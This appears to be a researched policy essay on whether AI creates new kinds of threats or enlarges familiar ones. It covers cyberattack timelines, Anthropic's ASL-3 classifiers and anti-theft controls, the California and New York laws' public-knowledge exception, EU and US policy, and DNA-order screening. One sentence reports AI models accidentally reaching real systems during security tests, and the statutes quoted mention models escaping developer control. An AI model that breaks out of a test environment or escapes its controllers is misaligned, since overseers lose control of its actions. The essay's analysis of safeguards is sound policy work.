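Whether easier discovery of software flaws helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on how fast people can repair them. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a speech in which the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. He said the project that maintains Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

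Once a repair for a software flaw has been written, every organization that uses the software must still install it. The NCSC found that even hackers linked to governments often got in through flaws for which a repair already existed. Suppose an organization takes 30 days to install each repair, and attackers need 60 days to make use of a flaw once it becomes public. The organization is safe, and it stays safe if AI cuts the attackers' time to 40 days, so an analyst would see no harm from AI. But if AI cuts the time to three days, attackers have 27 days to use every flaw. Steady progress in AI can therefore do no damage for years and then a lot of damage once attackers can use flaws faster than organizations install repairs.

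The problem could be worst for devices that people rarely update. In *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*, Geller (2026) reports newly discovered flaws in internet-connected devices and links them to continuing weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

Over a longer period, the same ability could favour defenders. If a program contains 1,200 flaws, and its makers use AI to find and repair 100 a month while new code adds 40, they will clear the backlog in 20 months, leaving later attackers far less to find. The British government has begun this kind of work. An AI project it planned as a four-week pilot went on to find hundreds of potential security problems, some of them critical, in live government systems. The government has also set aside £70 million for a centre that will search for flaws across the country's essential services.

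NCSC officials disagree somewhat about whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, or at least about when. In its annual report, the agency expects the "structural advantage" to stay with defenders, who control their own networks and can change them. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely for now. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports Chismon's view that AI-assisted attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. Both views could be right if attackers gain first and defenders gain more later, but the later gains would not help organizations attacked before then.

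OpenAI is restricting access to Astra to try to give defenders a head start. But it accepts that the restrictions will also stop some businesses and agencies from finding and fixing flaws in their own systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

### What attackers are doing

In late November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It attributed much of this to software that lets AI agents carry out attacks, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. But it said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that following standard security advice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers, but were noisy and easy to detect (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’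 in AI-driven attacks*).

The incidents so far look like more of the same threat rather than a new kind. Horne said in early November that the danger was growing "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers could find neglected weaknesses on a huge scale. Even when AI models from several leading companies accidentally reached real systems during security tests last summer, most used basic methods to get in.

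A week after its November warning, the NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two statements seem to conflict because the November warning was about what criminals do with the tools they can get, while the December post was about what the best models can do with their safeguards off.

Officials also seem to have disagreed about whether attacks are increasing. In early November they said that the exploitation of flaws had not yet risen in line with the record numbers of repairs. Three weeks later the NCSC reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. The number may have climbed in between, or the agency may have analysed more cases by then. Criminals may also have been using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, which would raise the share of attacks involving AI but hardly change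 the total.

Better data could separate these explanations, but only if investigators count each kind of attack separately. Suppose a country has 1,000 successful attacks in a year, and 20 of them use unknown flaws. If AI triples every kind of attack, there will be 3,000, including 60 that use unknown flaws, which would be a serious expansion of the old threat. If attacks using unknown flaws instead rise to 200 while the others stay at 980, the total grows by only 18%, and someone who looked only at the total might miss a tenfold rise in the attacks that are hardest to stop.

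Other signs of a new kind of threat would be unskilled groups breaking into well-defended organizations, or intrusions at many such organizations at once with no evidence of a person directing them. All of these signs are hard to record. Victims don't always learn how an intruder got in, an attack by an AI agent can look like an attack by a fast and patient human, and investigators may not identify a previously unknown flaw until months after someone first used it.

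The lack of such incidents is only weak evidence that the danger is small, because developers have guarded the models most capable of causing them. This protection may not last long. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, and its later tests found a smaller gap. If the gap were six months, anyone could download a model as capable as September's Astra by about March 2027. AISI cautions that its results don't show whether open models will match the recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, incident data from the following months will be much better evidence of the danger than anything available now, since attackers will no longer need to get past a developer's safeguards.

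## How the distinction should guide safeguards and law

People who use the distinction usually pair each kind of risk with a different response. If a model makes a familiar harm somewhat easier, its developer adds safeguards at release, in proportion to the increase, and governments strengthen existing defences. If a model creates a new kind of threat, its developer takes precautions while still building the model, before anyone has come to harm. OpenAI's High and Critical levels roughly follow this pairing.

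People can learn from familiar harms and tighten safeguards that prove too weak, but the first clear warning of a new threat may be a catastrophe.

These reasons are about how much people can learn in time and whether they can still correct a mistake. Novelty is only a rough guide to either. The pairing works badly when a familiar harm grows very fast.

### When a familiar harm grows very large

Suppose a developer needs six months to notice that criminals are misusing a model and to tighten its safeguards. If the misuse adds 1 unit of damage a month, waiting allows 6 units, which may be acceptable in exchange for learning which safeguards the model needs. If it adds 50 units a month, waiting allows 300, even if all the crimes are familiar ones. A new kind of attack with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year and 9,000 units of damage would add only 4.5 units of expected harm in the same six months.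 A developer that relied only on the labels "marginal" and "categorical" would guard against the new attack during development and wait for evidence about the familiar crimes. A single disaster of 9,000 units may be worse than its expected harm suggests, but that doesn't justify ignoring the 300 units of damage from familiar crimes.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company could restrict the model without first deciding whether the threat was of a new kind.

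In SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, California's legislature called for care in development and deployment "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law also requires the largest developers to send state officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models, normally every three months. This duty can begin before a model's release and applies to both old and new threats.

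A new kind of threat can also be small. If AI made possible a new but minor kind of fraud, few people would want a developer to stop training a model over it. Whether a threat is new matters more for deciding which evidence and defences people can trust, so a better rule would consider both how much harm the threat could do and whether it is new.

| | Familiar kind of threat | New kind of threat |
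|---|---|---|
| Small added risk | Ordinary safeguards at release, adjusted as evidence comes in | Early tests of whether existing defences work against it |
| Large added risk | Tight security and limited access before general release, with a rapid expansion of existing defences | The same controls from early in development, with work on new defences |

### Two ways to be wrong

A developer or government can mistake a new kind of threat for an increase in an existing one, or make the opposite mistake, and the two errors harm different people.

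If officials miss a new threat, most of the people harmed will never have used the model or had any say in its release. Defenders will lose too, because they will have spent their time and money preparing for the old kind of attack.

If officials see a new threat where there is none, the resulting restrictions mainly hurt people with legitimate uses for the model, such as a doctor whose question a filter blocks or a hospital that could have used the model to repair its software. The developer also loses sales. Batalis and Ouagrham-Gormley both worry that exaggerated fears draw attention and money away from protective measures that would do more good. These losses are harder to see than an attack, but some are just as permanent, such as the death of a patient because a drug arrived a year late.

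An earlier analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented California lawmakers with this trade-off. The committee noted critics' argument that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation, but also cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared.

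It matters who decides on precautions, because a developer may pay their full cost but bear only part of the loss they would prevent. Suppose, using invented figures, that precautions cost 20 units and would prevent a loss of 1,000 if the threat is real. For society as a whole, they are worth taking if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 2%. But if the developer pays the full cost, would bear only 40 units of the loss, and considers only its own interests, it will take them only if that chance exceeds 50%.

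A regulator can have the opposite bias. If the public would blame an official for the whole disaster but would notice only 2 of the 20 units lost to precautions, the official has a reason to demand precautions once the chance of disaster reaches 0.2%. Real developers and officials also care about other people, so the gap between them is probably smaller. It is still a good reason to make developers disclose their evidence to outsiders and to make regulators count the benefits that people lose.

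Some of these mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A developer can switch off a filter that turns out to be unnecessary, but cannot recall model weights after releasing them openly.

### Acting before the answer is known

In May 2025 Anthropic had to choose between these errors without knowing which one it risked. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also needed them if Anthropic had not yet established that the model was far enough below that threshold.

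Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on stand-in tasks, and that some outside testers found its performance "qualitatively" different from that of any model they had tested. Anthropic released the model with the stronger safeguards while it kept testing whether they were necessary. It still had to rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

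The ASL-3 threshold concerned help for people with basic training, which widens access to a known kind of harm. Anthropic therefore took a precaution that, under the usual pairing, is reserved for unprecedented threats. It said, as practical reasons, that it wanted the safeguards working before it was certain they were needed, and that it expected the first version to have faults that only experience would reveal.

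Anthropic's announcement says its safeguards target help that is "additive to what is already possible without large language models". They are not meant to block single facts that are commonly available. Experts had told the company that the processes of concern need a good deal of knowledge and skill and often fail, and that AI could contribute mostly through repeated conversations over a long period. Anthropic applies a marginal-risk test, with a pre-AI baseline, to the whole course of assistance.

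The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's replies and block a narrow range of material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also added slower monitoring after the fact, paid outsiders to report weaknesses, and planned to retrain the classifiers within days or weeks of finding one. Organisations Anthropic had vetted could get exemptions for legitimate work.

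The company used more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model. One limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold it. If a model took up 1,000 gigabytes and only 1 gigabyte could leave each hour, a thief would need almost 42 days to copy it, which would give the security team time to notice.

Anthropic expected the classifiers to block some legitimate requests and to need a moderate amount of extra computing. But it could remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 did not need them, so adding them was easier to reverse than releasing the model without them would have been.

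Acting on doubt can mean restricting a model indefinitely, but here firmer evidence did arrive, at least for a later model. According to Transformer, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 with ASL-3 protections based on abilities the model had shown. OpenAI gave the same kind of reason when it tightened its controls on Astra in August 2026. The evidence about Opus 4.6 does not prove that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections.

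### Public knowledge in California and New York law

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. All developers of the largest models must report serious incidents and avoid misleading the public about catastrophic risk, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing that risk. The law's definition of "catastrophic risk" therefore determines much of what companies must disclose.

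The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute by giving expert-level assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

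The law then makes an exception for public knowledge. It excludes the risk from information in a model's output if the public can already find that information "in a substantially similar form" somewhere else, as long as the other source is not itself a foundation model. The exception was not in the original bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

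New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and in March 2026 signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The amended text, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats the exception word for word and takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that both laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge, because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that they consider too burdensome.

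Under the exception, the other source must not be a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained model that people can adapt to many tasks. A developer therefore cannot rely on a rival's chatbot giving the same answer. This means the baseline does not rise with each new chatbot, as a post-AI baseline would, but it is not fixed at a past date. If people publish more detailed guides next year, the exception will cover more. The exception may be hard to apply to a website that publishes chatbot-written text.

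The exception seems sensible for a single fact. A company should not have to treat a sentence from a school textbook as a catastrophic risk just because a model repeated it. The case is much less clear when a model puts many facts together.

The words "in a substantially similar form" suggest that the exception does not cover the earlier example of a plan made of twelve scattered public facts, unless somebody has already published something much like that plan. The words would add little if it were enough for the separate facts to be public. The Supreme Court's reasoning about compiled criminal records supports this reading, although it concerned a different statute.

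Step-by-step help fits the exception even less well. If a user describes what has just gone wrong and the model works out why, no public page contains that answer in a similar form. The statute also describes the danger as "expert-level assistance", while the exception covers only "information". A tutor who teaches entirely from a public textbook, for example, still gives students help that the book doesn't.

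A company could argue for a wider reading of the exclusion by judging each answer separately. If 190 of the 200 answers in a conversation match something on the internet, the company might count 95% of the conversation as excluded, even though the other ten answers might have kept the project from failing. The text does not specify whether to compare individual answers or whole conversations. The narrower reading is better, but it might not prevail.

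Loose summaries could encourage the wider reading of the exception. The law firm Davis Polk describes the exception in the New York law as covering information that is "otherwise publicly accessible", but leaves out the condition about form. A compliance officer working from that description might exclude any plan made of public facts. Developers also write the first risk assessment themselves, and neither state treats a statement as misleading if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators could remove most of the doubt by adding a sentence saying that the exception does not cover help that combines public information, adapts it to a user's situation or corrects the user's mistakes. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are already based on a similar distinction.

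Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold unrelated to whether a threat is new. They don't cover a dangerous model trained with less. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

### Comparing models in Europe and Washington

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the code, how much checking a model needs depends on how its safety compares with that of another model. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), companies that sign must have qualified independent experts evaluate a model, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or the company cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The model used for comparison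 must already have been shown to comply with the code, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. If a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", its developer may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*).

This is a reasonable way to treat minor updates. If a company releases ten slightly different versions of a model that outsiders have tested thoroughly, ten more full evaluations would mostly repeat the original testing. But the comparison relies partly on benchmark scores, and benchmarks mostly measure known dangers. Two models could have the same scores even if one can do something that no benchmark covers. So the exemption suits small increases in familiar risks much better than new kinds of threat.

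Risk could gradually increase if each exempted model became the standard for judging the next. Comparing every version with the same fully tested model avoids this.

Elsewhere the code puts the burden of proof on the developer. Signatories to the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods to assess and reduce large-scale risks, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule those risks out. Anthropic used similar reasoning in its decision on Opus 4.

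American federal policy took a different course. In 2024 the Commerce Department published a report on open-weight models by its telecommunications agency, NTIA. It defined marginal risk much as Kapoor and colleagues had, but added that a risk must meet three conditions to count:

- It is greater with open weights than with closed ones.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
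- It comes from future open models, over and above those already released.

Together, the conditions exclude many risks. If open and closed models both made an attack ten times as likely, for example, that risk would not count as marginal. This makes sense for deciding whether to restrict open models in particular, which President Biden's executive order had asked NTIA to consider, but it would be a bad way to decide whether the attack was worth worrying about. NTIA anticipated this misreading and wrote that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to release an unsafe open model.

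The report advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. Monitoring has a serious flaw here, which NTIA described. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that would justify keeping a model closed might arrive only after its release. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages, for example to vetted researchers first, so that some of the evidence arrives before the developer decides whether to publish the weights.

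President Trump rescinded the order that commissioned the report. The report's advice to monitor was never binding, so there was nothing to repeal, but the report is now mainly of historical interest. The same order also required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders, and more has happened to that policy since.

### Screening DNA orders

Several experts Transformer interviewed thought the best protection against biological attacks has little to do with AI. Manheim said the "vast majority" of useful measures have little to do with it, and Batalis agreed. Götting favours several imperfect layers of defence, so that one may catch what another misses.

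The most frequently mentioned safeguard is screening orders for custom-made DNA, which laboratories buy from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders check whether the requested sequence matches one linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it.

Screening DNA orders works no matter where the customer's knowledge came from, so it is easier to justify than most safeguards on models. Suppose 10 attackers a year reach the stage of ordering DNA, AI raises the number to 30, and screening stops 70% of them. Nine would get through, fewer than the 10 who would have done so with neither AI nor screening.

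New threats are harder to screen for, because a list of known dangerous sequences may not include one that somebody has just designed with AI. If screening stopped only 20% of orders for such sequences, 24 of the 30 would get through. New threats therefore require tools that can recognise danger in an unfamiliar sequence. Checks on customers avoid this problem because they do not depend on recognising the sequence.

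In early 2026, Transformer reported that American law did not require anyone to screen orders for synthetic DNA. That began to change on 5 November, when the White House issued a national policy, 15 months after its deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out what the policy requires. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. New machines must refuse any job that the software has not authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

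The policy comes into force in stages and will apply in full from October 2027, though a later president could revise it without Congress. Even in full force, it will not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money, and they make up much of the market. A supplier that serves only these customers has little reason to pay for screening, and careful suppliers have to compete with it on price. Major American suppliers have therefore endorsed a law that would cover the whole market. Two bipartisan bills are pending, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, and NTI wants Congress to combine them early next year.

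Experts have broadly welcomed the policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news article based on reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. But he said it was uncertain whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. He hopes it will lead suppliers to screen all their customers.

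The policy also applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes separate initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that American rules may still spread, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States would have to follow them. That would avoid the need for a treaty, but it would do little about suppliers without American customers.

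Screening should keep access cheap and easy for legitimate scientists. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists this among four goals that the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio has set for 2030. Two others are that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and that 90% identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied to the suppliers that screen, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier would have about a 72% chance of reaching one that could catch it. Attackers do not choose at random, so the fourth goal is to keep them from learning which suppliers are weak.

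Even complete screening coverage would leave some routes to misuse open. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that screening is necessary but only one of many measures. She wants more money for vaccines and for preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic.
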